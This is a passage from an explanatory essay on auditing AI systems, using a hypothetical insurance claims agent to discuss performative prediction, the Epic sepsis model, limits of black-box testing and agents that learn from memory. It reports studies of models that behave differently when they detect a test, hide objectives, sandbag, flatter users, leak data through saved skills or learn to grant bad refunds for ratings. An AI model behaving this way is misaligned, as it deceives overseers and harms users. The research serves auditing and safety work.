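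D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests that target such differences. An auditor can compare results between subgroups, use data from a new source, or check whether changing one detail of a case changes the answer. These tests cover only the differences that somebody thought to look for. The image classifiers are much older and smaller than current language models, so the effect may differ in size in those models. But a larger classifier in the same study, trained on far more data, was also underspecified.

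### Decisions that alter their own outcomes

A system's decisions can change what it has to predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

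Suppose that 8% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk adds enough interest to raise the default rate by 0.2 points. A model trained on loans at the lowest interest rate predicts 8%, but once the bank acts on that prediction, 9.6% of borrowers default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 9.6%, and 9.92% default. After more rounds, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 10%.

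Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when it is the best model for the outcomes that its own use produces. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for its error on a case $Z$, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results from using it, a stable model $\theta_{PS}$ satisfies

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

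Retraining provably settles on a stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets some technical conditions. Otherwise it may never settle. In the bank example, if each extra percentage point of predicted risk raised the default rate by more than one point, every retraining would push the prediction higher.

A stable model can still be bad to use. The bank's predicted and actual default rates are both 10%, but its own interest charges cause a fifth of the defaults. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible however predictions influence outcomes, but also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. An auditor who checks only accuracy could approve a system that is making outcomes worse.

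Other predictions prompt people to prevent the predicted outcome. If a hospital alert leads a nurse to treat a patient in time to prevent an illness, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record because no illness followed.

A frozen system's track record may not yet include people's reactions to it, because those reactions can take time. Fraudsters might need months to learn which invoices the claims agent accepts, and they would have more reason to try if ten other insurers bought the same agent. A record from the early months would then be too favourable. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same outcomes, which would mean that the record already includes people's reactions.

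To find out how much a system affects outcomes, the auditor needs similar cases that people handled without it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report 94% accuracy. Only the first can measure what difference the system made, because it introduced the system in a randomized order, recorded when doctors overruled it and monitored its results for drift. The second let doctors use the system as they liked and kept only the accuracy figure.

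### The Epic sepsis model

Several of these problems occurred together in a model for predicting sepsis in hospital patients. Epic Systems, a US maker of medical records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had developed and validated it with data from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

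In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model scored 0.63 at ranking these stays above the others, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. With an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis both triggered an alert and had not received antibiotics in time.

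The model had not necessarily become worse since Epic tested it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes and timed its onset differently. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could gain accuracy from that suspicion without warning anyone earlier. Hospitals needed to know whether the model would warn them in time, but Epic's figures were evidence for a different claim.

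Tests elsewhere gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the original model's scores in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the model caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window at two county emergency departments.

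Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems:

| Measure | Original model | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
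| Share of alerted patients who developed sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better at every site, but a hospital still couldn't rely on another hospital's results. To catch 60% of cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

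This study had its own performative problem, because its definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do both. An alert might therefore have caused its own prediction to be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels and staff at all four sites were already used to alerts from the first version. Ideally, they would have run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Epic told them that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

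### Where records do predict

Not every track record stops being a guide. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) describes a model that predicts deaths after surgery and ran live in a hospital's record system. Its ranking score remained high, though it fell from the original test by a modest but statistically significant amount. The live test covered only inpatients, whereas the original data also included outpatients, so the different mix of patients may explain some of the fall.

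Other models have kept one kind of accuracy and lost another. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) tests a model of severe tooth loss, built from a 2016 US health survey and not updated since, against later surveys. By 2024 its score for ranking people by risk had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850. But the number of actual cases had fallen to 79% of the number it predicted, from almost exactly 100% in 2016. The model would still be useful for deciding whom to examine first, but planning how many dentists to hire would require a more accurate estimate of the number of cases.

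Updating a model does not always restore its accuracy. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) follows three models that predict surgical patients' risk of hospital readmission, death and pneumonia. From 2014 to 2023, all three became less accurate and less well calibrated. Updating restored both accuracy and calibration in the readmission model, after six recalibrations. In the other two, it kept predicted risks in line with actual rates but did not restore accuracy.

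An auditor can look for a stable domain by testing whether the early part of a record would have predicted the later part. To do this, the auditor splits the results by date and compares the same kinds of case, using the same definition of an error throughout. Agreement between the two parts is more convincing if the record includes a disruption, such as a recession or a bad storm season, and if results from several sites match. The original Epic model would have failed the comparison across sites.

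A domain that has been stable can still change, so the auditor should ask what keeps the relationship between cases and correct answers stable, and who would gain by changing it. That relationship is more likely to stay stable for burst pipes than for fraud, because people can change how they commit fraud when they know an agent will assess the claim.

Even for burst pipes, though, the claims agent's record would be too short if the agent had been kept unchanged from the start. At 100 claims a day, its 3,000 decisions cover only a month. If that month was June, the record contains no claims for frozen pipes, and the auditor would have to wait for winter or test the agent on claims from earlier winters.

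## What can testing from outside miss, and what does deeper access add?

Frozen pipes are an easy gap to fill, because winter is predictable and the insurer has old winter claims to test with. Testing for a condition nobody has thought of is harder. Suppose the claims agent always overpays invoices from one billing program because it misreads them when the tax is printed on a separate page, as that program always does. Few builders use the program when the auditor gathers test claims, so its invoices appear in one claim in 100,000. Then a large chain of builders adopts the program, and its invoices appear in one claim in five.

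### Conditions that are rare in tests and common in use

If a condition occurs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test cases, the chance that $m$ random tests include it at least once is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

If one claim in 100,000 has an invoice that triggers the flaw, 10,000 random test claims have a 9.5% chance of including at least one. About nine audits in ten would include none, and the agent's results would be the same as those of an agent without the flaw. By the rule of three, the auditor would need about 300,000 random test claims for a 95% chance of seeing one. Once the builders switch programs, the agent would overpay about 20 of its 100 claims a day.

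An auditor can count the flood claims in a record and see that there are few, but nobody would think to count invoices with the tax on a separate page. If somebody suspected the flaw, testing the system on one made-up invoice of this kind would expose it. A hint about where to look can therefore be more useful than another 100,000 random tests.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how far wrong an outside estimate can be in such a case. The main result compares a safe model with an unsafe one and rests on these assumptions:

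- The auditor sees only outputs and has no cases from real use.
- The unsafe model behaves exactly like the safe one unless some condition holds, and then its outputs are completely different.
- The condition occurs in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test cases and at least a fraction $\delta$ of cases in use.

Let $L$ be the difference in error rate between cases with the condition and cases without it. After $m$ random tests, any method of estimating the error rate in use will, for at least one of the two models, be wrong on average by at least

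$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

For the invoices, $\delta$ is 0.2 and $L$ is 1, so the bound is 4.5 percentage points. The proof is loose by a factor of two, and the same reasoning supports a bound of about 9 points. This makes sense because an auditor who has never encountered the condition can't tell whether the error rate in use will be 0% or 20%, and a guess of 10% would be 10 points off either way.

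Srivastava also considers an auditor who chooses each test in light of earlier answers rather than at random. The bound is then $\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$, which for the same numbers is about two in a million. It is small because the proof scatters the dangerous cases at random over all possible inputs, which makes them no more common in use than in tests. The scattering also means that choosing tests cleverly doesn't help to find them. Real conditions, such as snow on the road or an odd invoice, usually have some meaning, so an auditor who knows the trade can look for them. A third result, which relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, is that no feasible number of queries would be enough if the condition depended on a secret the auditor lacked.

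Srivastava argues that looking inside the model avoids these limits. Suppose that a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations, can flag cases in which the condition holds. Its quality $\gamma$ is the fraction of such cases it catches, plus the fraction of other cases it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. To estimate the error rate in use to within $r$, with a chance of failure of at most $\eta$, it is enough to have

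$$m \geq \frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

cases from use and as many test cases. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case, a margin of five points and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 62,000 of each.

This is a weaker argument for white-box access than it seems, because the auditor also gets cases from real use. If somebody could mark the agent's answers on those cases, about 740 marked answers would give an estimate with the same margin and confidence, without a probe. The probe is useful when nobody can mark the answers, but somebody first has to build it and measure its accuracy.

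These are all worst-case results and, as Srivastava acknowledges, they don't imply that typical models have hidden conditions of this kind. But they show that 10,000 clean tests alone cannot establish that an agent is safe wherever it is used.

### Models that recognise a test

The misread invoice is an accident. A model's behaviour could also depend on whether it appears to be under test, and then the tests would be unrepresentative however many there were. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identification. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's disposition, meaning how it would behave in every possible situation. Two dispositions $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are equivalent under a set of tests if

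$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$$

for every set of results $D$ that the tests could produce. One model might follow the rules everywhere and another only when something suggests a test. If the auditor's tests all contain that suggestion, both models pass, and a perfect score only shows that the model has one of the dispositions that would pass.

An auditor can expose an agent that merely trusts familiar builders with an invoice from a new one. It is harder to separate a model that follows the rules from one that recognises tests, because any new test may also look like a test. Test claims might be tidier than real ones, for example, or arrive in unusual batches. A model may also behave differently in tests without any strategy, because it has learned habits that work on test-like inputs and fail on messier ones. Santos-Grueiro notes that this explanation and a strategic one predict the same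 test results.

To show that this can happen in practice, Santos-Grueiro used only ordinary training methods to produce a version of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, that complied perfectly when the prompt made clear that it was a test but behaved differently when the prompt only implied this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier model with test awareness, which Hua and colleagues studied in 2025. Researchers made these models to study the problem, so the models show that test-dependent behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in products.

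The auditor could slip invented claims into the claims agent's ordinary queue, as researchers did with fictitious CVs, and compare the results with those from an announced test. A clear difference would mean the announced test is poor evidence of how the agent handles normal work. Matching results would be reassuring only for the kinds of claim the auditor invented, and only if those claims looked real.

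### When the audited party can switch models

Some auditors have to allow for a company that might manipulate the audit to pass. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study a company that shows the auditor one model and replaces it afterwards. The new model must give the same answers to every question the auditor asked, since the auditor could ask them again, but it may answer any other question differently.

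The auditor wants to know the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions, which can range from −1 to 1. Suppose that the company's type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers at all. Godinot and colleagues prove that, after the audit, the possible values of this difference span a range of

$$2 - (a + b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the fractions of each group that the auditor asked about. The formula doesn't depend on which people the auditor chose or what the answers were. Therefore no strategy for choosing questions can beat random sampling, because with so flexible a model, the answer about one person reveals nothing about the next.

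Random sampling also does little to narrow the range. If the auditor checks 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8 out of a possible 2, because the new model could refuse everyone unchecked in one group and accept everyone unchecked in the other.

Few models can produce any pattern of answers, so Godinot and colleagues extended the result to models that can match any answers on a limited set of cases while staying accurate on the rest. They also tested four types of model. On a dataset of about 22,000 people, simple linear models left little room for switching, while flexible tree-based models could leave almost the whole range open. The results cover yes-or-no decisions and group differences of this kind, so they don't directly apply to an agent that writes letters and sets payments.

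The theorem depends on the company being free to switch models. If the auditor holds a sealed copy of the model and can check that the company uses the same one, random sampling works as well as it does in ordinary statistics. That check requires some access beyond queries. Godinot and colleagues hope their work will persuade people to give regulators such access.

### Casper and O'Neil on what auditors need

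Casper and colleagues list five weaknesses of black-box audits. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and must guess which ones matter. They can't study the parts of a system separately, such as a model and the filter that screens its outputs. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable. And finding a failure from outside gives auditors little information about how to fix it.

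Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms commercially, rejects all five points in her mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She agrees that an outside audit can't locate a fault or say how to fix it, but she thinks that is a job for engineers. In her view, an auditor decides whether something is going wrong, and an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a conflict of interest. She thinks most explanations of algorithms are nonsense, and she doesn't care about biased reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

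O'Neil replies that she doesn't need to guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get, which show how the system treated real people. Casper and colleagues would class these records of a company's past decisions as outside-the-box access rather than black-box access, because they are information about how people use the system. O'Neil gets them because the company cooperates or a regulator insists. She is defending the use of outcomes as evidence, and someone who could only send queries to the system would not have those outcomes.

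She is right about questions of what a system has done. If the insurer wants to know whether the agent paid one ethnic group less than another for the same loss, it should compare the payments. The auditor needs the claimants' ethnicity and a fair way to decide which losses are the same, but neither requires access to the weights. If the payments differ, no finding about the agent's internals would change that.

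Casper and colleagues have the better case on failures that haven't happened yet. A record can't show how often an agent would approve a kind of forgery nobody has tried, or whether a model still has a dangerous ability that its developer trained it not to display. With white-box access, auditors can train a copy of the model further and see whether the ability returns. They can also search for failures using gradients, which measure how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, instead of guessing. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models began as white-box attacks on open ones, so refusing access to auditors doesn't keep these methods from attackers.

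The dispute about biased reasoning is harder to settle. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) tested language models on four simulated tasks: court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The usual outside test changes the words that reveal a person's gender or race and checks whether the decision changes. It can miss bias because the model may also associate other details, such as occupation, with gender.

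Cyberey and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal representation instead. They found a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the activations that corresponds to a concept such as gender. For each case, they removed whatever the activations $\mathbf{h}$ already contained along that direction and then added a chosen amount $\lambda$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = (\mathbf{h} - \rho\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}) + \lambda\,\mathbf{v}.$$

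Here $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $\rho$ is the amount to remove. If the model's decision changes as $\lambda$ varies, it depends on the concept. This method found substantial dependence on protected attributes even where the outside test showed little or no bias.

This counts against trusting a single discrimination test, but it doesn't refute O'Neil, who asks for a set of tests. Cyberey and colleagues confirmed the bias with a better outside test, though the internal test had shown the need for one. An auditor also can't learn from an internal dependence how many real applicants would get a different decision, and has to go back to outcomes for that.

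### What auditors with different access have found

Researchers can compare kinds of access by planting a flaw in a model and seeing who finds it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams with different kinds of access search for it without knowing what it was. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four found it. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and the same people can't repeat the search once they know the answer. In another 2025 experiment, Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

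Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI agent, which can repeat the search as often as necessary. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 unwanted behaviours that it did not disclose when asked directly. One behaviour was always flattering users, and another was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each examination it could name ten suspected behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right.

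With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its searches. The three most useful tools were all black-box tools that used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the agent, and they raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. These tools require more control over the model's input than a customer usually has in a chat window, so an auditor might have to negotiate even for this access.

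White-box tools gave mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. On models trained more thoroughly not to admit their behaviour, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. One tool, which altered activations to make a model more honest, reduced overall success to 22%. Models then often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

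These results don't show that internal access is useless, because much depended on how well the agent used the tools. The agent failed to understand good evidence from some of them. When it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, for example, one tool showed internal features connected with the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable auditor might have made the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, so even the 58% could be too optimistic for real audits.

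Outside access works much better on simpler models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare from 25 facts about each patient, and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a certain group of patients, and others treated a known risk factor as protective or contained an implausible jump in risk. GPT-6 Astra then audited every model three times. It could run calculations and get predictions for any patients it invented, but it couldn't see the weights and wasn't told about the planted flaws.

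Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script that Liu and Yang wrote, knowing what kinds of flaw to expect, found all 24 flaws. They also let Astra use the weights of two of the unflawed models, both neural networks. Its description of a network then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the network's predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone, so the weights added almost nothing.

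These audits were easier than an audit of the claims agent. The models had 25 inputs instead of free text, and each answer was an exact risk score, which revealed more than a yes or no. The planted groups also contained 6% to 13% of the patients, so the experiment doesn't show whether a query-only auditor would find a condition that affects one patient in 100,000.

Finding the real problem is only part of the work, because an AI investigator can also report false or minor ones. Of the 1,089 problems that Astra reported and a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these were real but small jumps in risk, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. The ten guesses in the other experiment create a similar problem, because up to nine of them can be wrong in a successful search. An auditor who relies on an AI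 investigator should confirm each finding on the model before reporting it.

### What interpretability can add

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internals represent and do. In 2026 their work is most useful to auditors as a source of leads. Sheshadri and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations into features that people can often label. One of their models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. In one group, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 searches with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. The agent then asked about those subjects and observed the behaviour directly. Two black-box tools did better still, with 15 out of 16.

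An auditor can present such a finding without asking anyone to trust the autoencoder, since the evidence is the behaviour the agent then saw. Using interpretability to show that a problem is absent is much harder. Casper and colleagues suggest one way, using the example of a model that adapts its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to treat the two differently, and this would be stronger evidence than any number of sample conversations.

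The argument is sound if the classifier is good enough, but a failed search may only mean that the model stores the information in a form the classifier can't read. Even if a classifier can recover a claimant's ethnicity from the agent's activations, the agent may not use that information. Changing the activations, as Cyberey and colleagues did, tests whether it does, provided that the change affects only the intended concept. They report evidence that their method isolates the concept better than changing words does, but an auditor would have to check this again for a new model and task.

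Nobody can yet inspect a large language model thoroughly enough to certify that it contains no unwanted behaviour. Researchers have so far explained only particular features and answers, such as how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. An auditor can therefore say that a specified internal test found no sign of a specified problem, and should also say how well that test detects the problem when someone has planted it.

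Records are often easier to interpret than weights. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors can use the results of a developer's internal tests to find what those tests left out, and can use details of how the developer collected its training data to decide which biases to look for. The claims agent's memory is in ordinary language, so the auditor can search its 3,000 notes for a rule such as "trust invoices from this builder" and then test whether the agent follows it. If one of the vendor's engineers once reported that the agent misread an invoice with the tax on a separate page, the auditor could learn from that report about a flaw that 10,000 random tests would probably have missed.

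## How much do systems change when they learn in use?

The claims agent had no notes when it decided its first claim. It now has 3,000, and at its current pace it will add another 3,000 in a month. An auditor can read all of them and still not know how much they have changed the agent's decisions. Researchers have begun to measure such changes by giving one model different memories, or the same memory at different stages of growth, and comparing its behavior.

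### How a stored case changes a decision

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe how such agents generally work. After each task, the agent has a record of what it did and the feedback it got. It condenses these into a short note and adds the note to its memory $M$. When a new task $x$ arrives, a search picks the few notes that are most relevant to it, $M(x)$, and places them in the model's input beside the task. The output is

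$$y = \pi_\theta([x;\, M(x)]),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its fixed weights $\theta$. Language models readily continue a pattern they find in their input. If the notes show that similar claims went well when the agent paid, it becomes more likely to pay this one.

Retraining changes $\theta$ instead. It needs a batch of cases and can change the system's behavior on any input, including kinds of case that were not in the batch. A note takes effect as soon as the agent saves it, but only on cases for which the search picks it. Notes are also easier to undo. If the insurer deletes them, the same weights will behave as before, whereas there is no simple way to delete one case from a retrained model.

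Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied both kinds of change. To study retraining, they let two small models invent coding problems and train themselves on the solutions for 200 steps. Every ten steps, they gave the models a standard set of harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell gradually, although the training data the models generated contained nothing explicitly harmful.

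### What happened when agents used their memories

To test the effect of memory, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of an agent's work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history linked certain actions with good feedback and ended with a new request for which repeating the action could harm the user or the business. Seven leading models of 2025 answered the requests, and a language model and a person judged the answers. One model, whose history linked reassurance with good feedback, told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average, 71.8% of the answers were unsafe when the models had the histories, and none were unsafe without them.

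They also tested a coding agent that had drawn its own lessons from three rounds of ordinary software work. It refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before it learned from that work. It successfully produced such code for 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter.

A separate simulation ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, with ten test queries after every ten rounds. The agent's safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

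The result comes from one scenario and one model, and ten queries are a coarse measure. Even if all ten answers are safe, the unsafe rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, so the agent could have been getting worse for some time before the check at round 60.

It is easy to see why rewarding a bad shortcut would cause trouble. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of entirely harmless tasks can also make an agent less safe. They let seven models collect notes from harmless work on simulated websites and in simulated households, then gave them harmful requests. Notes make the input longer, which might affect a model by itself, so the researchers also ran a control in which extra instructions of the same length replaced the notes. For web tasks, the agents carried out the following shares of the harmful requests:

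| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore mattered far more than their length. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that most of these notes explained how to complete a task but not when to stop. Adding more such notes to the input made the agent even less safe.

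Some of these cases, however, do not reflect a loss of caution. The agent had already tried the harmful task and failed at it, and the notes helped it succeed by getting its answer into the right format. In the household tests, this explained 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 27% for GPT-4o.

Zhao and colleagues checked the household agents every 20 steps as their memories grew. The rate of harmful actions rose sharply at first and then stayed high. In longer runs of around 800 steps, the agents' behavior worsened further.

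The claims agent could develop a similar habit. If most of its notes describe honest claims that it processed and paid, the notes will mainly show it how to pay claims.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, used the same design with 40 cases on 11 newer models. Some of them had also worked on the earlier study, so this was not an independent replication. They measured the share of unsafe answers without any history, with a history, and with a history plus a warning in the prompt. Averaging their figures for the four fields gives these results for five of the models:

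| Model | No history | History | History and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 63% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 78% | 38% |
| Kimi K2 | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 13% | 78% | 83% |

The effect of memory differed widely between fields, which the averages don't show. In customer service, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 10% or less of the requests without a history and to at least 90% with one. In sales, those ten models already gave unsafe answers to 40% to 80% of the requests without a history, so memory explains only part of their final rates. GPT-5.2 gave no unsafe answers in finance with or without a history.

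Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on this test, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiments it became less safe when given harmless notes. An auditor therefore can't conclude from one memory test that memory doesn't affect a model.

### How closely laboratory agents resemble deployed ones

The hand-written histories show what a model does once it has a misleading memory, but not how often an agent at work would acquire one. In the 100-round simulation, the agent did form the bad lesson itself, but from simulated customers. Real customers may give high ratings for bad decisions rarely or constantly.

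In a study closer to practice, *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 real messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The assistant's privacy breaches and other violations mounted over time, but so did those of an assistant with no memory. The emails themselves had become more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse, so the rise alone does not show that growing memory made the assistant less safe.

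To separate the two causes, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of the memory at different lengths and gave each copy the same test requests, without letting the agent store anything new. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent's answer was unsafe with memory but safe without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to something in memory. Across eight types of memory, such violations became more common as the memory grew. In one typical failure, a medical assistant answers a patient's question about diabetes with details from another patient's file.

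Shuffling the earlier messages made little difference, so their accumulated content mattered more than their order. Many of the test requests came from a set that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so the rates are much higher than an office should expect. A random sample of ordinary requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used four agents that people can install today: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. When a procedure works, these agents can save it as a "skill" and follow it again later. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and tells the agent to save it as the team's standard. Much later, somebody asks for the standard scripts, and the agent installs the one that sends out private files along with the rest.

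Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. The agents worked through sequences of nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, then did three harmless tasks in a new session with only their saved skills. All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills, and 15 did harm in the new session. Learning also improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so a vendor who measured only usefulness could easily miss the problem.

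Even these agents were not in ordinary use. All four ran on the same underlying model, and few employers would give an agent malicious instructions in nearly half of its tasks. For the claims agent, the nearest equivalent would be a determined group of fraudsters whose claims keep succeeding. The studies are good evidence that memory can change behaviour substantially and harmfully, but very little evidence of how much a particular deployed agent has changed, which the insurer would have to measure.

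### Updates that help and safeguards that work

Learning can also make an agent safer. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a household agent that learned to prevent hazards, such as by waiting until food was cooked before turning off the stove. The agent trained on 60 episodes, and after every 20 the researchers froze its memory and tested it on the same 90 separate episodes. Its handling of hazards improved at each check. But its memory was already about avoiding hazards before training began, because the researchers had given it one example for each type of risk.

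Liu and colleagues found something similar when they let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents could rewrite the file that holds their standing instructions. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The share of attacks that succeeded fell for all four models, from 53% to 33% for the most vulnerable and from 3% to zero for the least, a drop of one attack. About a third of the forum's 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness, so the agents had been reading a lot of advice to be careful.

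Agents may also lose little of their existing skill as they learn. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) measured how much worse agents became at tasks they had already mastered. Agents that learned through memory lost 2.3% on average, and protecting memories that had a good record reduced the loss to 0.7%. These small losses are reassuring about competence, but an agent that keeps its skills can still become too willing to use them.

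The simplest safeguard is to tell the model that its memories are for reference only and that it must decide for itself. In Shao and colleagues' 40 cases, this reduced unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%. The warnings Liu and colleagues tried helped some models a great deal and others not at all, and Seed-OSS-36B did slightly worse with the warning.

Controls on the memory itself have done better. Mao and colleagues' method, SafeEvolve, checks a skill when the agent writes it, removes unsafe steps, and checks the skill's record again before reuse. In tests on OpenClaw, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. SafeEvolve also removed some steps that later tasks needed, so the agent completed fewer harmless tasks in that session. A second version, which replays harmless tasks before accepting a repair, nearly eliminated this loss and still reduced harm by 16 percentage points.

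*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise proposes testing a lesson before it enters long-term memory, because a lesson that improves the task at hand may contain an unsafe shortcut or apply too broadly. Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks notes when the agent retrieves them, before the model answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the violations in their tests, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmless requests it would also stop.

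Storing examples of refusals also helps. When Zhao and colleagues added notes in which the agent had refused harmful tasks, the rise in harmful actions largely disappeared, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. Similarly, a claims agent with many notes about rejecting fraudulent claims might start to reject honest ones. An auditor who tests such a safeguard should therefore count both harmful actions and failures to complete harmless tasks.

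### When the provider changes the model

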